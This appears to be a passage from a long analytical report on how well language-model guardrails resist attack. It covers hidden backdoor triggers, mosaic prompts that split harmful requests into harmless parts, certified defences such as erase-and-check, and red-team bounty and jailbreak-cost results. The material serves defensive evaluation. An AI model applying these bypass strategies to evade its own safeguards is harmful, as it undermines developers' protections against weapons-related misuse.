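A trigger that is common in use but practically impossible to find in tests depends on someone having secret information. Srivastava constructs one from a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Srivastava acknowledges that the result holds only if testers can't compute the function even in the easy direction. Cryptographers normally let everyone do this. The bounds concern worst-case models, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models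 have hidden triggers.

Srivastava also proposes estimating harm with a probe that detects the trigger in the model's internals, and calculates how many samples should be enough. But the formulas for correcting the probe's mistakes contain an error. If the trigger appears in 10% of inputs and always causes harm, and the probe is right 90% of the time both with and without the trigger, the formulas give a harm rate of about 1% instead of 10%. Access to internals may still help testers, but this calculation doesn't establish how many samples they need.

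### Harmful requests in harmless parts

Attackers can get around a guardrail without a specially built model by splitting a harmful request into parts. Glukhov and colleagues described this approach in 2023 and called the parts mosaic prompts. As a harmless example, a student whose school has told a chatbot not to write essays could ask for an outline, then for facts about each point, then for help with a few sentences at a time. A filter that checks each exchange separately may not flag any of them, even though the student ends up with an essay.

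In the security game for guardrails, the attacker wins only if a single exchange is harmful. A developer could therefore have an ε of 0 while attackers assembled harmful answers from acceptable parts. Applying the harm predicate to everything an attacker has received would fix the definition, but the guardrail would then have to link all of that person's exchanges, possibly across several accounts. Splitting a harmful request requires some expertise, since the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, so it may be of little use to a novice. But it requires no cryptographic assumption and no flaw in the classifier. For a developer who trusts the model, splitting is a more pressing limit than the time-lock theorem.

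Glukhov and colleagues also argued that harmfulness can be undecidable, meaning that no program can judge it correctly in every case. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) develops this argument. For example, no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it would ever delete a user's files, so no guard can exactly enforce a rule against writing such programs, however much computing power it has. The paper concludes that anyone who writes such a rule should expect errors in its enforcement.

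A claim that states ε and f already allows for errors, so undecidability doesn't refute it. A guard could also block every program it can't prove safe, so that it never breaks the rule but has a higher false positive rate. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* warns that the excluded material may itself be needed for safety, as it would be if the guard blocked a program for removing malware.

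## Certificates for a bounded set of attacks

Researchers have proved bounds for attackers who can change an input only within fixed limits, but nobody has proved a useful bound for attackers who can write any prompt. A certificate is a proof that a classifier's decision stays the same for every input within those fixed limits, regardless of the attacker's computing power.

### Randomised smoothing

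Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier and build a new one that takes a vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
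3. Return the label with the most votes.

Suppose the winning label would get a share p of the votes if the number of copies were unlimited, and p is above one half. Then the label stays the same for every altered picture within a straight-line distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. Colour values are scaled to run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. An attacker could reach this distance by changing 100 values by about 30 steps each, or 10,000 values by about 3 steps each.

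The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. Even for that one, a change of length |δ| leaves the winning label with a share of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ )

which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than R. In the example, a change of length 1 could reduce the winning share from 99% to 63%, but not to a losing one. The proof assumes nothing about how the original classifier works. It is also the best possible, in the sense that nobody who knows only p and σ can prove a larger radius.

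This guarantee requires a lot of computation because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. With only 100 copies and σ = 0.5, the radius could not exceed about 0.75 even if every copy got the same label.

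Noise also hides part of the picture. The table shows their results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A service that needs only a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. A guardrail would have to block those inputs or pass them to a slower check. The service also draws new noise for every input, so any answer could differ from the true majority. Cohen and colleagues capped the chance of this at 0.1% per answer, but an attacker who can try 1,000 times might in the worst case have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A developer who promises security against many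 queries therefore needs a lower cap, which means more copies or more abstentions.

### Inputs the attacker only partly controls

Smoothing can work for other numerical data if the defender knows which numbers an attacker can change. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied it to language models that look for intruders in measurements of network traffic. An intruder can choose the size of the packets they send but not how the server replies. Li therefore added noise only to the features that an intruder controls directly (14 to 27, depending on the dataset). When Li added noise to every feature, the detector abstained on up to 68% of samples.

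After training models on noisy examples, Li certified between 55% and 100% of samples on two of three datasets against changes of up to 0.05 in every controllable feature, on a normalised scale. Without that training, three of the four model-dataset combinations reached only 14% to 33%. The threat model also includes changes of 0.30. Changing 14 features by that much moves a sample a Euclidean distance of about 1.12, which is more than the median certified radius at any noise level tested.

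A chatbot user controls every word of the prompt, so a certificate for text needs some other limit on the attacker. Researchers usually limit the number of tokens the attacker may add or change.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered attackers who start with a harmful prompt and add tokens to disguise it. Automated attacks at the time often appended about 20 tokens of gibberish. Their procedure, erase-and-check, can use any filter that labels a text as harmful or safe:

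1. Run the filter on the prompt as it arrives.
2. Delete up to d tokens in every way that matches the allowed attacks, and run the filter on each remainder.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags it or any of the remainders.

To prove this, suppose the filter flags a plain harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds at most d tokens to it in an allowed way. One of the deletions in step 2 removes exactly those tokens, so the procedure runs the filter on P itself and blocks the modified prompt.

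The detection rate on any set of plain harmful prompts is therefore a lower bound on the detection rate after an attacker has added up to d tokens to each. The developer can measure this bound without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on harmful prompts from AdvBench. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set. These are also the certified rates, although a perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 97%.

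An automated attack that added 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past the DistilBERT filter when the filter was used alone. With erase-and-check and d = 20, the same filter is certain to catch all of them.

Erase-and-check can certify against more added tokens than a majority vote could because it blocks a prompt if even one remainder is flagged. Kumar and colleagues show that requiring most of the remainders to be flagged would limit the certificate to at most d/2 added tokens. They can use the stricter rule because they protect only against harmful prompts that look safe. A user has no reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful, but someone who wants an AI agent to ignore a document might make that document look harmful.

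### How the checks and false positives grow

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of n tokens, a suffix requires d + 1 checks, and one block inserted anywhere requires n·d − d(d − 1)/2 + 1. If the attacker may scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the procedure has to check every way of deleting up to d tokens, so the number of checks is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, j) for j from 0 to d. The table gives the totals for a prompt of 100 tokens.

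| Where the attacker adds tokens | Checks for d = 3 | Checks for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,751 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Each check can flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If these mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one would grow with each check, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. At the example detector's false positive rate of 0.5%, the 21 checks for a suffix would then reject 10% of harmless prompts, and the 1,811 checks for a block would reject nearly all of them.

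In practice the mistakes are correlated, because the remainders are so similar, and training can also make them rarer. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to recognise shortened versions of harmless prompts as safe. With blocks of up to 30 tokens, the procedure passed 98.3% of harmless prompts and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. With up to six scattered tokens, it passed 99.2% but took 28 seconds per prompt. The prompts were easy, such as requests to explain supply and demand, and averaged about 14 tokens. Even so, the 1.7% blocked in the first case is more than three times the example detector's false positive rate.

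The certificate also forces some false positives because it covers every short addition to a flagged prompt, including those that make the prompt harmless. For example, a forum moderator might paste in a harmful request and add "Does this message break our rules?" The question is shorter than 20 tokens, so if the filter flags the request alone, erase-and-check has to block the moderator's message.

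Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions. One that checked a random 30% of the remainders caught more than 90% of the automated attacks, but a version that skips any remainders has no certificate.

### Certified text defences of 2025 and 2026

Erase-and-check covers only added tokens. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies text classifiers against any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a total number of edits. It uses a form of smoothing that deletes tokens at random instead of adding noise. Random deletion often leaves the same tokens from the original text and an edited version, so the votes on the two texts overlap, as they do for two similar pictures. Long texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and still make sense, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length.

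Huang and colleagues tested four tasks, including spam detection, which is fairly close to a guardrail's job. Their method certified more than 50% more edits on average than earlier methods, and its accuracy on unedited text was at most two percentage points lower. Each certificate took 4,000 runs of the classifier. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but this may amount to only about five more edits. Each additional edit lets the attacker choose a position and one of about 50,000 tokens, which multiplies the number of texts by a million or more.

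*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger certificates for a language model's refusals. The method hides a random selection of the user's tokens, gets a decision from the model and repeats this many times. The paper reports that, with 70% of the tokens visible, the method certifies 73.5% of harmful prompts against five edits, and the average certified radius is 14.6 edits under one attack.

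These certificates rest on an error in the theorem. Let ρ be the chance that all the edited tokens are hidden. The attacker can change a vote only when at least one edited token is visible, so at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes can switch. Each switch lowers one total and raises the other, so the winning margin has to be greater than 2(1 − ρ). The proof derives this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ. With 70% of tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single edit, so the margin would have to be greater than 1.4. A margin can't be greater than 1, so the method certifies nothing at this setting. Even the mistaken condition would allow at most seven edits with the 100,000 samples that Cheng and colleagues used.

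Under the correct condition, the model must see fewer than half of the tokens for the method to certify even one edit. With 10% visible, the method can certify up to six edits, but the model's score on a general knowledge test falls to 34.2%, compared with 67.9% at the recommended setting. Cheng and colleagues also found that their method cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. That measurement doesn't depend on the theorem, but it covers only an existing attack and is not a certificate.

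Other guarantees assume something about the attack. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its original certificate, set out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, assumes that the attacker's suffix stops working once a given number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by allowing the suffix to still work with a small probability. But neither proof rules out a suffix that survives such changes, and an adaptive attacker would look for one. *CluCERT* (2025) calculates its radius on filtered text, so the radius counts changes to that text, which may differ from the number of changes the attacker made to the prompt.

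### Outside the certified set

Translating a harmful request or paraphrasing it well changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning. A new framing, such as a story around the request, may keep the original words but add several hundred tokens. These are ordinary attacks, and a certificate for 20 added tokens or five edits covers none of them. Kumar and colleagues suggest future work on certificates that allow changes to the harmful prompt itself, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

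A larger radius would not solve this. The harmful prompts in AdvBench average about 16 tokens, and replacing 15 of them can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A certificate with a radius of 15 would require the guardrail to block both. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure here, because a few edits can reverse a text's meaning and many can leave it unchanged.

A certificate also does not cover harmful prompts that the underlying classifier misses. With erase-and-check, the Llama 2 filter missed 8% of plain harmful prompts, and an attacker who finds one of these may not need to disguise it. A certificate for additions to a list of known prompts therefore gives no upper bound on the chance of a bypass in the security game for guardrails, where the attacker may submit any input. It does give a bound in a narrower game, where the attacker must start with a prompt that the filter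 flags and may add at most d tokens. If the filter is deterministic, the chance of a bypass in that game is zero, for any amount of computing time and any number of queries.

Kezins and colleagues tried to make distance better reflect meaning by measuring it inside the classifier. They took the activations that three classifiers computed just before the final score for 10,000 toxic texts, and drew boxes around them. The score rises with a weighted sum of the activations, so its lowest value in a box is always at a corner, which a computer can find immediately. If that corner scores above the threshold, the classifier flags every text whose activations fall in the box.

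Kezins and colleagues found that every set of boxes they tested contained points the classifier would let through. They could not turn those points back into text, and there may be no text that produces them, so this doesn't show that attackers can exploit them. A box without such points would also be hard to interpret, because a new harmful prompt may fall outside it. For the classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing.

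They also modeled the toxic texts with bell-shaped distributions instead of boxes and calculated how much of the distributions lay above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two error rates, they report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures are averages over a fitted distribution, so, like benchmark scores, they provide no guarantee against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

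### Guarantees for a classifier that may abstain

One line of theory puts no limit on how the attacker changes an input. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the classifier abstain and let it see a whole batch of inputs before it decides on any of them. The classifier learns from n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows everything about it and has unlimited computing power, then takes n new inputs from the same source and replaces as many as they like with anything at all. The algorithm, called Rejectron, responds as follows:

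1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a small share e of the batch.
3. Abstain on the inputs where the two disagree, and repeat the search on the rest until it finds nothing.

The proof assumes that the true labels follow some rule of the same type as h. That rule agrees with h on every training example. If h were still wrong on more than a share e of the batch, the search would not have stopped, because it could have found the true rule. The algorithm also rarely rejects ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

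Let v be the VC dimension of the type of classifier, which is the largest number of inputs that such classifiers can label in every possible combination. With probability 1 − δ, the share of the batch that gets a wrong label and the share of the original inputs that the algorithm would reject are both at most

e = √( (2v/n)·log₂(2n) ) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)

Both abstaining and seeing the batch are essential. An attacker who finds one mistake can fill the batch with copies of it, and a classifier that judges each input separately will get them all wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters, with near-copies of misclassified images making up half the batch. SelectiveNet, which can abstain but doesn't look at the batch, had an error rate of 77%. The follow-up paper *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) stresses that unlabelled test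 inputs are provably necessary for this kind of guarantee.

A live guardrail can't wait for a batch of inputs, because each user expects an answer within seconds. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service could run the algorithm once a day and review what it rejects. That could work for offensive images, which a website can take down later, but not for instructions that a user has already read.

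The number of examples required is also a problem. A simple probe that takes a weighted sum of 4,096 activations and adds a constant has a VC dimension of 4,097. By the formula, bringing e down to 1% takes about 2.6 billion labelled examples and a batch of the same size. Large language models have far more adjustable weights. The formula may give a larger number than a particular task needs, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some tasks the number must grow in proportion to v/e².

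The assumption about the true rule also fails. Whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking, and developers change their policies, so no fixed rule based on the text is always right. If the best available rule is wrong 1% of the time, then in the worst case no algorithm can guarantee that its error rate on the attacker's inputs and its rejection rate on ordinary inputs are both below about 3.5%. The limit on rejections also applies only to inputs like those in training, so if honest users take up a new topic, the algorithm may reject all their requests.

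Even if a guardrail met every condition, the guarantee would limit only the share of wrong decisions. In a batch of a million prompts, an e of 1% allows 10,000 mistakes. An attacker who submits 100 harmful prompts in that batch could get all of them past the guardrail, and the guarantee would still hold.

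## Attack cost measured by red teams

Nobody has a useful proof about attackers who may write any prompt. A developer can instead hire a red team, people who attack a system to test it, and record how many hours, queries or dollars a bypass takes. A guardrail that costs $100,000 to bypass will deter many attackers, so this measurement can partly substitute for the missing upper bound on ε.

A developer learns more from a red team's successes than from its failures. If a red team finds a bypass in 30 hours, the fastest bypass takes at most 30 hours for people with the same skills and tools, and perhaps far less. If the team finds nothing in 3,000 hours, that only puts an upper limit on how often that kind of search succeeds, and someone with a better idea might still find a bypass in ten minutes.

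### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Much of the published evidence concerns Constitutional Classifiers, the guardrails that Anthropic developed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

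Sharma and colleagues gave this list to a language model trained only to be helpful, which wrote requests and answers for every category. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless requests so the classifiers would not learn to block too much. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

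In the first large test, participants had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about such weapons. Each answer needed at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and the top reward was $15,000. Of the 405 people Anthropic invited, 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that these participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, nobody got more than six.

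One report initially looked like a successful attack, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, though a real attacker would still have had the answers.

If discoveries happen at random at a steady rate, a search that should produce three on average will produce none only about 5% of the time, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. When a search finds nothing, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below three per search. For a 4,720-hour search that found no universal jailbreaks, that means fewer than one per 1,600 hours or so, which is about what forty people work in a week. The test could not rule out a rate just below this bound.

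The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points but used 23.7% more compute. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Four of them passed all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

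One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is well within the range the first test left open, so the two results are consistent with both guardrails being equally strong. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could update them and investigate suspicious users.

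Sharma and colleagues asked red teams to find a single universal jailbreak because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell which are wrong. Willison was disappointed by this goal because a partial jailbreak would also reveal a worrying gap. Prioritizing universal jailbreaks is reasonable, but an expert who lacks one piece of information needs only one answer, so the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak overstates the effort that expert needs.

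### Cheaper classifiers that read the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues began by attacking the first version further and found jailbreaks in which the prompt and the answer could each look harmless when read alone. Some of these attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. This loss adds to the attacker's cost, because wrong instructions waste time and materials. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce capability less.

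The first remedy was an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues then put an even smaller classifier in front of a newer one. The first stage reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the second, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't block an honest user, so the first stage can be small and fairly inaccurate. The two-stage design, newer models and better engineering together cut computation by a factor of 5.4.

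In the final system, a probe replaces the small classifier. It reads activations from every layer of the protected model and scores each token as the model writes. Training it is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with perfectly ordinary text. Let zₜ be the probe's raw score for token t, before σ squeezes it into a probability, and let z̄ₜ be the average of the raw scores for that token and the 15 before it. The training procedure minimises

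Σₜ wₜ · error( y, σ(z̄ₜ) ), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

y is the label, and the error measures how far the probability is from it. The weights wₜ are largest where the probe's harm score is highest, so a low score on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange adds almost nothing to the total error. A single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets most of the weight, which makes sense because one alarm is enough to stop an answer. The averaging prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm.

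When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

z = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe combined with a text classifier did better than two text classifiers combined, apparently because the probe and the classifier made fewer of the same mistakes. The evaluation was static, and Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining scores on the test data, although equal weights did almost as well.

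Cunningham and colleagues then ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged traffic may have been real attacks, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of all traffic. They compare this figure with 0.38% for the first version, but much of that improvement came before the new design. Their rebuilt version of the older system, with separate input and output filters, refused only 0.073% of traffic.

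### Thirteen discoveries, then two, five and one

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four systems through a bounty programme. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single jailbreak got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found and the rate per million queries. The intervals assume that these discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.

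| System | Discoveries | Queries | Rate per million (95% interval) | Compute, older system = 100 | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

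The interval for two discoveries runs from the smallest to the largest expected count that makes a result of two reasonably likely. An expected count of 0.24 would give only a 2.5% chance of two or more discoveries, and an expected count of 7.22 would give only a 2.5% chance of two or fewer. Dividing these counts by 226,000 queries gives an interval of 1.1 to 32.0 discoveries per million queries.

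Chance could easily explain why the exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older system, although Cunningham and colleagues present the difference as substantially greater robustness. The exchange classifier's interval covers nearly all of the older system's interval. The two systems had 15 discoveries between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both were equally hard to break, it would have had 3.7 of the discoveries on average, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

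Even the final system, with its single discovery, is not clearly better than the first on this evidence. If the two had equal discovery rates, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries. If they shared the first system's rate, a result at least this good would occur only about 4% of the time. But this comparison pools three different guardrails, and it deserves a little less weight if chosen after seeing the results. A test with an 80% chance of confirming that a new guardrail halves the discovery rate would need roughly 2.6 million queries on each system.

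The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals show, because a participant who finds one jailbreak may submit several related ones, so discoveries are not independent. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be harder to jailbreak than their rates suggest.

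The computing figures are much better supported than the discovery rates. Cunningham and colleagues show convincingly that a guardrail of this kind can use little compute and rarely interfere with honest users, but their evidence that it is harder to break than the one it replaced is weaker.

### Thirty hours or 1,736

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and the person who found the one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. Either figure could be used to measure the effort an attack takes. The 30 hours are an upper bound on the time the quickest attack takes someone who already has the right skills and ideas. An organisation that hired a similar crowd, without knowing who would succeed, would have to pay for an average of 1,736 hours per discovery. That average is very uncertain because it is based on a single discovery, and its Poisson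 interval runs from 310 to 69,000 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of any system they tested. However, the shortest of thirteen discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if the guardrails are equally strong. In the two-stage cascade, the average time to a high-risk vulnerability was 33 hours. They report one jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions from the exchange classifier system, which took 100 hours, and four from the older system, which took 27 hours on average.

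None of the bounty participants found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the two-stage cascade. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was therefore a poor guide to what was possible. Zero successes in 569,000 queries puts a statistical upper limit of about 5 per million on the success rate, but only for queries from people like the participants. The outside experts searched differently, so no number of additional bounty queries would have put an upper limit on their success rate.

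A bounty also attracts only as much effort as the reward justifies. At $100 an hour, $35,000 pays for 350 hours, and most participants will not win. Someone who expected to need 1,000 hours would stay away, but a state or a terrorist group might still try. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours the outside experts needed, which would be the most useful measure of attack effort in the paper. They also report no corresponding result for the final system.

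### The price of a universal jailbreak

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured attack cost in dollars and compared several companies' models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, with more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They attacked through each company's ordinary API, so the results reflect the model's own refusals and any guardrails together.

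The 360 harmful requests in the test covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues narrowed the field in steps:

1. Try each combination on 8 requests in a domain, and keep it if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 others, again with a threshold of one half.
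3. Try those that remain on all 72 requests in the domain, and call a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75%.

A jailbreak only had to reach this threshold in one domain. The average cost is the money spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost with random search |
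|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | estimated above $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. Someone with that expert's experience would usually need to try only one or two. The costs in the table are therefore for an attacker who has good tools but doesn't know which work best.

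FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model, and most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one domain.

Timm and colleagues used automated graders to identify harmful answers. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to average a score of 75%. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows, and the cost lower. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were correct. They cite recent research in which the loss of capability that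 Cunningham and colleagues measured disappears as models improve.

### How the cost formula works

An attacker needs one jailbreak and can stop after finding it, so the average spent on dozens is not quite the right price. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues model an attacker who tries combinations in random order, screens each with a few queries and tests the promising ones thoroughly. The expected cost is

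c · ( K₁ + s·(K − K₁) ) · ( V / W ) · r

Each query costs c. The attacker screens each combination with K₁ = 8 queries and discards it if fewer than half succeed. A share s of combinations passes, and each of those gets a full test of K = 103 queries. K comes from a standard calculation of how many queries it takes to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. The first two factors together give the average cost of testing one combination.

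V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test, so the attacker has to go through V/W of them on average. To calculate W, Timm and colleagues take the measured success rate p of each combination and add up

Pr[ at least 4 of 8 succeed ] · Pr[ at least 78 of 103 succeed ]

They use p itself in the first probability. In the second, they use an adjusted rate that counts any p up to 50% as zero and any p above 90% as certain success.

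Suppose that a query costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, and 20 in 1,000 are expected to pass both tests. Testing a combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries on average. The attacker goes through 50 combinations, makes 875 queries and spends about $88.

The last factor, r, raises the modelled cost when the successful combinations resemble one another. If ten successes were all the same, r would be 10, and the cost would be the same as if there were only one. Timm and colleagues reason that ten different weaknesses expose a model more than ten versions of one weakness. That may be true for an attacker who explores the possibilities systematically, but the formula assumes an attacker who draws at random. In a pool of 1,000, that attacker finds one of ten identical successes just as quickly as one of ten different ones, so r makes the modelled cost too high for them.

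Outside biology, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology, the tests found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skips the screen and gives every combination the full test would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. The announcement gives a price of $24 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5, compared with $206 from the formula. Timm and colleagues found that varying the settings changed the prices but not the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

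### What "none below $14,000" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no combination passed, so W is practically zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In these cases, Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, by the same reasoning as for a search that finds nothing. The bound is then one third of the cost of testing the whole pool. They report a bound of $14,200, which implies that the full test would cost about $42,600.

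The appendix gives a bound of $14,200 both for attackers who screen and for those who skip the screen, without explaining why the two are equal. When almost nothing passes the screen, screening cuts the queries per combination from 103 to about 8, so by the formula the bound for an attacker who screens should be about a thirteenth as large, or roughly $1,100. The appendix also gives $14,200 for every model and domain without a finding, although the companies charge different prices. Even $1,100 is well above the modelled costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two stronger models would still cost more to attack. But the data would no longer support FAR.AI's headline claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold.

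Even if $14,200 is right, it is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent $4,260 would have about a 26% chance of success. The bound also allows up to 0.3% of the combinations to be universal jailbreaks, which would be 300,000 in a space of 100 million.

The most important limit is that none of the attacks adapted to the model under test. Timm and colleagues left out methods that refine a prompt based on the model's responses, because running them for every combination would have been too expensive. They write that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the test is least informative about the two models that did best. Automatic prompt refinement did work against Fable 5 in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus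 4.8 Models*, though that study counted individual successes instead of universal jailbreaks.

The leaderboard is therefore a large static evaluation that also reports attack cost. It gives strong evidence that the two weaker models are vulnerable, because jailbreaks for them exist and cost little to find. For the two stronger models, it shows only that one kind of cheap attack is unlikely to work. In its announcement, FAR.AI likewise calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

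### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also attacks models before and after their release, often with the companies that develop them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. These jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

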